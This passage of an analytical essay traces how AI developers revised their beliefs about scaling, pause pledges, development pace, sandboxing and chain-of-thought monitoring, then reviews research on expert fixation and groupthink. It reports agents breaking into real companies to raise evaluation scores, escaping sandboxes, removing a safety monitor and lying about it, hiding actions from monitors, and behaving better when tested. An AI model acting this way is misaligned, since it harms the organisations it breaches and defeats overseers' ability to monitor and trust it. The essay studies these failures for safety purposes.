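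OpenAI changed its methods here but kept its representation of the problem. Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company that May, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end. OpenAI never adopted that view. In 2025 the GPT-4.5 team described pretraining as compression, according to a summary by Weights & Biases, which sells machine learning tools. Pachocki said the same in 2026. He said reinforcement learning drew out what pretraining had already put into the model, so two years of progress from reinforcement learning gave him no reason to change his description.

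Kaplan interprets similar curves differently. He treats reinforcement learning as a way to raise capability without changing the loss, so he doesn't think a limit on loss would be enough. He also discloses that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, less than a tenth of what the old trend implied for GPT-5.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

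Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The original version, as quoted by PC Gamer, said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its own safety procedures. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge.

The company's explanation is unusually useful, because it sets out the original reasoning and grades it. Anthropic (2026) lists four hopes from 2023:

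1. The policy would force the company to build safeguards before it launched new models.
2. Other developers would adopt similar policies.
3. When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act.
4. By the time the safeguards became too demanding for one company, governments would be helping.

Anthropic says the first two largely came true. It built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and activated stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

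The third hope mostly failed because the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models arrive before such long studies finish. The fourth hope failed as well. Governments moved slowly, and the research organisation RAND judges that the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft can't currently be met.

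Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also notes that the policy had an escape clause from the start. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this to cases where any rival was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore weaker than many people believed, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

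They also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This could make the company worse at measuring the danger the policy was meant to control.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It is keeping its existing safeguards and will publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. As Williams and Freund describe it, the company previously started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals did less. It now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

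This changed how Anthropic represented the problem. The company had asked what it must do before its own models were acceptably safe, and it now asks what a single company can usefully do when the total risk depends on everybody. Its description of the problem now includes competitors, and version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments that relate to them. In Argyris's terms this is double-loop learning, since the company changed the standard as well as its behaviour.

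Double-loop learning can also lead to worse policies. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a costly and therefore believable warning to governments, while a report in which the company says the risk is too high but defends releasing the model anyway would attract less attention. They disliked the new policy at first but came around to it because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That reasoning seems right but incomplete. The pledge had conflicted with the assumption that a cautious developer must stay at the frontier, and Anthropic changed only the pledge.

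### The pace of development

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 38-page essay about the dangers of powerful AI. He described the passage ahead as "both turbulent and inevitable" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and wanted society to prepare for it quickly. Semafor reported around the time of the policy change that both he and the head of Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without regulation.

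People outside the companies had asked for a slowdown much earlier. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling on developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the leading developers didn't stop. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later.

Anthropic's position on the pace of AI development changed in steps during 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 4 June it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. At the same time, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. That month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opened by comparing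 political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree creature, which presented the slowness of government as the problem. On 12 September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing AI development.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) relays TechCrunch's summary of the plan, which called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. The news agency ANI reported three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others.

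Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that Amodei was right. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, but on 29 September he and six companies signed a legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

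Altman had already changed his position somewhat by September. After the July attack on Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that developers might have to control the rate of progress to give society time to adapt. Axios reports that he also raised the matter with White House officials.

Pachocki's essay in November was OpenAI's attempt to make the idea measurable. Kaplan welcomed it but objected to relying on one number. A limit set at a log-perplexity of 0.88, for instance, would have caught GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. He also fears that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores. IT之家 reports that he prefers a combination of measures:

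- benchmarks of the finished model's capabilities
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- tracking how much AI speeds up AI research
- auditors inside the companies
- a delay before a developer uses a new model internally to build its successor

The delay is the most interesting item because it addresses self-improvement directly and doesn't require agreement on how to measure intelligence. But almost three months after Amodei's essay, the two companies most in favour of pacing were discussing which measures to use and hadn't agreed on a limit.

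This partly changed how developers represented the problem. They had treated the speed of AI development as a fact to which companies and governments had to adapt, and they came to see it as something developers might choose together. They did not reconsider whether one company could slow down alone, or whether powerful AI was coming anyway. The new plans are based on the assumption that it is, and are meant to make it arrive later and under better control.

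### Isolated test environments

Developers test what their models can do in cyberattacks by having them attack practice systems inside a closed environment, known as a sandbox. The test is safe only if the sandbox really is closed. OpenAI described a small warning in the safety report on o1 that it published in September 2024. When a practice system failed to start during a test, the model used a mistake in the setup to reach part of the machinery running the test, and got the answer that way. It didn't reach the internet. By then, researchers outside the companies had been arguing for at least two decades about whether anyone could confine a capable AI system.

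OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026. Its agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios, they did so on their own initiative to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

Anthropic made the same mistake and took months to find out. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Harmful software from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

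OpenAI first responded by strengthening its existing approach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for new safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Half a year after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

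OpenAI's repairs soon failed. In September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and suspended training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI did more during this pause than it had in August. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes training environments that work entirely offline, behind several layers of defence. OpenAI also had teams of its strongest agents try to break out. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found before restarting, and that they found no easy escape route that they could also have hidden from its monitors.

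One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A sandbox depends on much software that its owner didn't write, and a mistake anywhere in that software may be enough to compromise the sandbox.

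In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, also found several weaknesses. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, though neither had verified this. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

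In August OpenAI had mostly changed its methods, repairing a sandbox in the belief that a good enough one would hold. In October it went further. It stopped assuming that isolation worked and began treating that as a claim its own best models should try to disprove. The test will need repeating with each new model, since a stronger one may find a way out that its predecessor missed. OpenAI still believed it could contain such models well enough to keep training them, and 11 days would have been very little time to decide otherwise.

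### Monitoring written reasoning

Reasoning models seemed to offer a safety benefit, because chain-of-thought monitoring could sometimes catch a model planning to cheat. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that this monitoring worked well for finding models that tricked their tests.

Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning had critics before reasoning models existed, including some at the companies that used the method. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' written explanations could leave out what had influenced an answer. In 2025, Anthropic gave reasoning models hints and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only about a quarter of the time. That July, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Pachocki, called the method a fragile opportunity.

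OpenAI continued to rely on the method, and its August 2026 plan for better safeguards still included expanding it. Three months later, Pachocki was calling for a successor. His prediction of further decline covers methods for auditing alignment in general, so it is somewhat broader than a claim that this method has failed.

Kaplan gives a more specific reason for worry, which is that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. When progress came from making models reason longer in writing, much of the new ability depended on text that people could read. If more of it now comes from renewed gains in pretraining, monitoring that text may reveal less, even when nobody has tried to make the model secretive. Kaplan also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling the content of its chain of thought when asked to.

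He still expects the method to help with concrete misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitoring model stronger as the monitored one grows. Anthropic's larger recent models also score better on its automated alignment tests, where lower is better, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But Kaplan warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a better score might partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

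In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. The incident is a reason not to rely heavily on one kind of monitor, though it doesn't show that written reasoning has become unreadable.

OpenAI still wants to know what a model is thinking. So far, it has changed only its preferred way of finding out, and that change is mostly still a plan. It expects to use some better tool, which it has not announced.

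### What moved the companies

Incidents and rivals' successes may have forced these changes, or people inside the companies may have argued their colleagues into them. Looking at what came first can partly distinguish the two explanations.

Incidents best explain the change on isolation. OpenAI had its own warning from o1 almost two years earlier, and the general argument for isolation was far older, but the company moved frontier training offline only after agents had broken into other companies and another model had escaped in September. Altman said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". People inside OpenAI may well have been pressing for better containment before July, but if so, they hadn't prevailed.

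Anthropic called for a coordinated pause on 4 June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, so the attack can't explain Anthropic's call. Anthropic instead cited its own measurement of how much code Claude was writing. The attack explains Altman's shift much better, so the two companies seem to have made the same change for different reasons. Over a thousand employees across the industry also signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, which makes it even harder to separate the influence of arguments from that of events.

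Internal argument clearly played a part in the new Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic led its development and published a detailed defence of it, but much of his case concerned what other companies and governments were doing. The doubts about models' written reasoning came largely from experiments by the developers' own researchers, and no single accident prompted them. The move to reasoning models had mixed causes. Researchers at OpenAI had built o1 before GPT-4.5 came out, and giving reinforcement learning priority became easier after GPT-4.5 disappointed and a rival's smaller model did well.

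What the companies published also adds a little to the evidence that one frontier developer can influence the others. Pachocki cited Amodei's essay as a reason for releasing OpenAI's curve. After the release, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remarked that this was more than Anthropic had done, and Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow. Kaplan's curve appeared four days after Mowshowitz's post.

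In all five cases, someone had raised the objection well before the company acted on it, and events seem to have affected when companies changed their minds more often than they supplied the idea. This evidence is limited in two ways. Almost any belief has had a critic somewhere, so a search that starts from changed beliefs will almost always find one. The list also leaves out any beliefs that survived incidents or good internal arguments, so it can't show how reliably either one changes a company's mind.

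### Commercial interest

A sceptic would say that the companies mostly changed their minds when it suited them. The new Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. Anthropic removed a promise before keeping it became a burden, and a company executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed heightened competition and weak regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the *Wall Street Journal* oversimplified but wasn't wrong in attributing the change to competitive pressure.

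The timing of another revision also invites suspicion. The old policy required Anthropic to make a formal case for safety once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Four months later, Claude was writing most of the company's code. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so Anthropic might not have declared the old threshold crossed, but it no longer had to decide. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.

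Self-interest could also explain the other changes. Smaller pretraining runs left OpenAI with more chips for its customers. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay also read as a positioning statement, and companies in the lead have less to fear from a speed limit than companies trying to catch up. By November, Anthropic also had public shareholders. Meta and xAI were both behind, so this explanation fits Zuckerberg's coolness toward a limit but not Musk's enthusiasm for one.

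Some of the decisions had clear downsides for OpenAI, which interrupted its most important training twice and gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving it shows that OpenAI will sometimes accept a visible loss, though safety may not have been the only reason, since a model like that is also a bad product and a legal risk.

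The sceptic's best evidence is that none of these five changes led a company to leave the frontier or to doubt that large trained models are the way to AGI. A company protecting its business would keep both positions, but so would a company that had examined them honestly and found them sound, and an outsider can't tell from the changes which of these happened.

| Change and date | Earlier belief | Earlier challenge | Trigger | Time taken | What the companies did differently | What changed |
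|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route to capability, 2024–2026 | Larger pretraining runs bring most gains | Press reports and Sutskever, late 2024 | o1's success; GPT-4.5's disappointment; shortage of chips | About a year from o1 to GPT-5; pretraining gains back by early 2026 | Relied on reasoning models, then improved pretraining again | Means |
| Pause pledge, February 2026 | One company can bind itself and others will follow | Anthropic's own doubts, 2023; wider escape clause, 2024 | Blurred thresholds; rivals; slow governments | 2 years 5 months | Replaced the pledge with Risk Reports and non-binding goals | Representation |
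| Pace, June–December 2026 | Rapid progress is a given | Open letter, March 2023 | Automation of coding at Anthropic; the July attack for Altman | About 3½ years from the letter | Promised embedded evaluators; proposed shared limits | Representation, in part |
| Isolation, July–October 2026 | Test environments are closed | Long-running outside debate; o1's behaviour, 2024 | Break-ins at real organisations; September escape | Almost 2 years from o1 to the attack, then 3 months | Paused training; moved it offline; set agents to break out | Means, then representation in part |
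| Written reasoning, November 2026 | Reading the reasoning reveals misconduct | Turpin and colleagues, 2023; developers' own researchers, 2025 | Accumulating research; stronger pretrained models | About 3½ years from the first tests | Called for a successor, not yet available | Means, mostly planned |

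## How well do experts notice that their own framing is wrong?

Before a company can change how it describes a problem, somebody has to notice that the old description no longer fits. Psychologists have studied how people notice this, mostly with puzzles whose answers the experimenter already knows. Nobody has such answers for AI, but scientific publications and forecasters' records give some idea of how well experts do without them.

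### Stuck on the checkerboard

*In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, describes an experiment in which people were asked to cover the mutilated checkerboard with dominoes or prove that it couldn't be done. A graduate student in chemical engineering, who surely knew enough mathematics to follow the proof, worked on it for 18 hours and filled 61 notebook pages without finding the colour argument.

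Kaplan and Simon compared four versions of the board, all with the same geometry. One was blank, one had coloured squares, and two had a word on each square, "black" or "pink" on one board and "bread" or "butter" on the other. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints. The other two groups fell in between. The words "bread" and "butter" are unexpected on a board and come as a pair, while colours are easy to mistake for decoration.

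Solvers could also find a cue in their own failures. If an attempt leaves two squares uncovered, those squares always have the same colour. Someone who asks what the failures have in common, instead of treating each as bad luck, has nearly found the proof. *What makes an insight problem?* treats Kaplan and Simon's account, in which heuristics narrow the search, as an exception to the general failure of information-processing theories to explain insight. If Kaplan and Simon are right, people can look for a new representation deliberately instead of waiting for inspiration.

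The experimenters could print a helpful word on each square because they knew which property mattered. A research programme doesn't get that kind of help, but its staff may have useful knowledge from elsewhere. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better on the mutilated checkerboard and had less of an "Aha!" experience when they solved it. Chess players are used to thinking about the colours of squares, since a bishop can never leave its own colour, so the useful representation was already familiar to them.

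### Practice with a method that works

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how quickly a successful method can blind people to a simpler one. He asked participants to measure out a set amount of water using three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

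Luchins gave people five practice problems with the same solution, then some that also had a shorter one. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80% of people missed the shorter method. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, such as getting 25 from jars of 28, 76 and 3. 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had not done the practice problems.

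Warnings help to some extent. When Luchins told people "Don't be blind", more than half found a short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). (Psychologists use *Einstellung*, German for a mental set, to describe this kind of fixation.) But Luchins knew that a short solution existed. A manager who tells a research team to keep an open mind usually doesn't know whether the team is missing anything, and the team has probably heard the advice before.

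Luchins had the impression that extra practice made no difference. Crooks and McNeil tested this by giving people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems, and found that flexibility fell steadily as the number rose. The result may not apply to engineers who have spent ten years on one approach, because the people tested had only just learned the method, and engineers also learn a great deal else in that time.

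### Chess players who look for a better move

Chess is a better test because players' ratings measure their skill precisely. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed 34 strong players a position in which White can force checkmate in five moves with a "smothered mate", a manoeuvre that every good player knows, or in three moves with a less familiar one. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. All of them saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter.

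| Players | Found the shorter mate | Other experts' prediction | Weaker players, smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | – | – |
| International masters | 50% | 86% | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | 74% | 13% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 59% | 0% |

The last column gives results for club players rated three standard deviations below the experts in the same row. They saw the position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. The familiar idea therefore lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, who would have almost no chance of beating them in a game. The bottom row is weak evidence for this, since two groups that both score zero may still differ a lot. The groups were also small, with only six grandmasters. But the researchers found a similar drop in a second experiment with four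 other positions and different players.

Everyone who missed the shorter mate found it after the bishop moved, so they had the necessary knowledge. They had also looked for about as long as the players who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds. They had no sign that they should keep looking, because the smothered mate does win the game.

The predictions in the table came from twelve experts who had seen both solutions. One of them said no master would miss the shorter one, but nine of the eleven masters missed it. If experts in other fields also overrate their colleagues, an expert's assurance that the field would have noticed a better approach deserves little weight.

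*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes how the same researchers used eye tracking to study what players do while they look for alternatives. Candidate masters said they were searching for a shorter mate, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered one. None of them found the shorter mate, while every player in a second group found it in an altered position without the smothered mate. The first idea also had a lasting effect, as players who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, while comparable players who hadn't seen it took 37.

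The players sincerely believed they were considering alternatives, so an expert's sincere report of having done so is poor evidence that they did. The eye-tracking experiment included only candidate masters, so it can't show how grandmasters escape a wrong framing.

Chess players let go of a familiar idea more easily when it is clearly bad. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* describes an experiment in which Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold tracked the eyes of 17 novices and 17 experts. When the familiar move was good but not the best, the players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. When it was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. OpenAI's history with sandboxes is consistent with this, since break-ins at real companies changed more than years of argument had. A method that keeps producing decent results may be harder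 to question than one that fails badly.

### Does expertise make people rigid?

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), the management scholar Erik Dane uses the term "cognitive entrenchment" for a high degree of stability in how an expert organises knowledge. He thought experts could avoid the loss of flexibility that earlier research suggested comes with expertise. In his theory, entrenchment also depends on the environment and on where experts direct their attention, so an expert who works in a changing field, or who spends time on work outside it, should be less rigid. This implies that AI researchers should be fairly flexible, because their field changes every few months. But if most of those changes happen within one approach, they may give researchers little practice in questioning it.

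The chess results count against the simple claim that expertise makes people rigid. Among these players, flexibility rose with skill, and the odds of finding the shorter mate fell by a factor of almost four for every 100-point drop in rating. In the second experiment, grandmasters and international masters found the best move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Some of the strongest players saw it immediately, and those who didn't nearly always found it later, so their advantage didn't come only from recognising more positions at first glance.

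By contrast, when Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer, deep changes disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', though the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that bridge with new rules is a different game, in which the bridge players are no longer experts. They also doubt a well-known finding that waitresses and bartenders misjudge the water level in a tilted glass, because a more controlled replication found the opposite.

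Their objection is fair if the question is how experts behave within their own field, but when a technical programme's representation is wrong, its staff are in much the same position as the bridge players. In the chess positions, the goal stayed fixed and the grandmasters were better at searching among moves that every player knew to be legal. Solving the mutilated checkerboard requires giving up the search for arrangements and counting the squares of each colour instead. The chess experiments show that the best experts are good at finding a better solution within a representation, but not whether they are also good at replacing it.

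A third chess experiment tested that question more directly. The researchers showed three positions in turn to twelve players who specialized in the same opening. A standard plan works in the first position, fails in the second because of where a bishop stands, and works again in the third because a knight has also moved. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan in the third position, and none of the other players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan but dismissed it because the bishop was still on the square that had ruled it out.

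AI offers a similar example of how an objection can be correct at first and mislead people later. Many researchers gave up on neural networks around 1970, when computers were far too slow to train large ones, and much of the field remained sceptical long after computers had improved.

Chess players also find out quickly when they are wrong, unlike experts in many other fields. Bilalić and colleagues cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts kept their theories after their predictions failed and discounted the evidence. A senior figure in a field without such quick feedback may not have a grandmaster's flexibility.

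### When an eminent scientist dies

A field can change even when its leading members don't, because new people come in. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth triumphs only when its opponents die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tests for this effect in biomedical research.

They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared the 3,076 narrow research areas in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar areas whose eminent scientist had lived. They assigned papers to areas by subject, using titles, abstracts and keywords, so an outsider's paper could count even if it cited nobody in the area.

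In their statistical model, a death multiplies the expected number of papers by $e^{\beta}$, so the percentage change is

$$100\,(e^{\beta}-1).$$

After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers ($\beta$ = −0.232), while scientists who had never written a paper with the dead scientist published about 8.6% more ($\beta$ = 0.082). These outsiders published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, with no clear increase in the less-cited half.

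Most of this growth came from people who had previously published little or nothing in the area, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the area's central questions but used newer ideas and cited mainly research from outside it. This is at least consistent with the idea that outsiders bring representations that insiders lack.

Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had mostly kept away because they didn't want to challenge such a prominent scientist, not because the scientist had suppressed them. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on a federal panel that judged grant applications in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. The increase was also larger after the deaths of more eminent scientists, which fits this explanation. But it was smaller when the dead scientist's collaborators held influential positions or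 received much of the area's funding, so living colleagues may have kept some people out. The researchers acknowledge that these comparisons between areas are only correlations.

The study provides even less evidence on whether the fields had been wrong. A paper can be highly cited without being right, and the newcomers' papers didn't overturn the existing understanding, according to a measure of how far new work displaces earlier work. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, so their contributions took the place of papers they would have written in other areas.

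Earlier researchers tested Planck's claim on real scientific revolutions and found little evidence that established scientists accept radically new theories more slowly than novices do. Theories that prevail in a revolution usually have very strong evidence behind them, so eminent scientists may do more to slow ordinary changes of direction than to block revolutionary ones.

Azoulay and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to industrial research. They also expect insiders to take over more often in fields that need expensive equipment, because those fields have rules about who may use it. That is a serious limit for frontier AI, where an outsider may need a data centre to test a rival to today's largest language models, whereas a modest grant may be enough to try a different idea in biology.

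### Forecasters who moved and forecasters who didn't

Tetlock later worked with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, on an experiment about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the danger. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 0.12%. (Both figures are medians.)

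Neither side moved much towards the other. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them, about 20 percentage points, by only about one point.

This doesn't prove that either side was being rigid. If the two sides expect much the same events before 2030, those events can't do much to settle their disagreement about 2100. The groups were also closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the probability of such an outcome at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%. A good part of the disagreement therefore depended on the deadline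 and what counted as a catastrophe.

Short-term forecasts are easier to judge. In a tournament that the institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached it in July 2025. In 2026 the institute again concluded, from recent benchmark results, that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who is wrong about the general pace of AI will be wrong about many benchmarks at once, so these errors shouldn't be counted as independent. But they do suggest that the experts hadn't fully corrected for the earlier surprises.

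Other forecasters have revised their views a good deal. The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. At the end of that year, it released a new model in which coding is fully automated about three years later than in its earlier model. The group moved the date mainly because it now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that milestone.

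In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's dates earlier again. They estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Publishing revisions in both directions, with reasons, is much better than quietly keeping an old number. But it doesn't make the latest date right, and a forecast that moves by years within a few months can't have been very secure.

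Large groups of researchers have revised their estimates too, but their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. The survey asked other researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they answered 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Instead, the change in wording moved the answer by 69 years, compared with 13 years for a year of surprising progress.

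### Probabilities and possibilities

All these revisions changed the probability or the date of something the forecasters had already thought of. The AI Futures Project changed its dates and its model but still expected AI to automate coding first and then AI research. Adding a possibility that nobody has considered is harder, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows why. For possibilities $H_1,\dots,H_n$ and evidence $E$,

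$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(E\mid H_j)\,P(H_j)}.$$

A possibility that starts with zero probability stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose a solver of the mutilated checkerboard considers two equally likely explanations for failed attempts. Either coverings are rare and 99% of attempts fail, or the solver is being careless and 90% fail. After 20 failures, the solver should be 87% sure that coverings are rare. The solver has updated correctly, but both explanations assume that a covering exists.

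Now suppose the solver had given a 1% chance to the possibility that no covering exists, and divided the rest equally between the other two. After 20 failures that chance would be only about 2%, so the possibility would still seem not worth pursuing. After 500 failures it would be about 75%. A small initial probability is enough for the solver to end up favouring this possibility, but only if they are patient enough to keep trying through many failures.

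Forecasters can reserve some probability for "something we haven't thought of", which the philosopher Abner Shimony called the catch-all hypothesis, but they can't use the formula to update it. The formula also needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and nobody can say how likely 20 failures are if the truth is something nobody has thought of. Pachocki's expectation of unknown abilities at a lower log-perplexity has the same problem.

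Changing a probability is also much less work than adding a new possibility. A forecaster can replace 5% with 15% and leave the rest of a model alone. To add a possibility, someone has to think of it, work out what it predicts, take probability away from the others, and go back over evidence collected to answer different questions. Forecasting surveys usually give experts a list of outcomes that someone else has normally written, and don't ask them to add to it.

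Forecasters get a warning that their list of possibilities may be incomplete when something happens that every possibility on it made unlikely. The superforecasters got this warning from the Mathematical Olympiad. A single surprise may be bad luck, and it doesn't show them what to add to the list, but they can look for what their mistakes have in common, which helped people with the checkerboard problem.

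## How good is the evidence for groupthink?

The chess players and puzzle solvers in those experiments worked alone, but people in a company work things out together. When they all end up sharing a mistake, the popular explanation is groupthink, a theory with little research behind it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years, while textbooks taught it as fact. They suggest that the urge to agree, which Janis had warned about, may have helped his theory spread.

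### Janis's chain of causes

Janis proposed a chain of causes, so researchers can test it one link at a time. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set it out roughly like this:

1. The group is cohesive, which usually means that its members like one another or value belonging to it. Janis thought groupthink could not happen without cohesion.
2. The organisation has structural faults. The group may be cut off from outsiders, have a leader who pushes a preferred answer, lack a methodical way of deciding, or consist of people with similar backgrounds and beliefs.
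3. The group is under stress, for instance from an outside threat, recent failures or a moral dilemma.
4. Members strive for agreement and show the eight symptoms, such as self-censorship and the illusion that everyone agrees.
5. They then decide carelessly. They consider few options, search poorly for information, ignore the risks of their favourite and make no backup plan.
6. The decision will probably fail.

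Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the model and finds that researchers have adequately tested only a few.

### The historical cases

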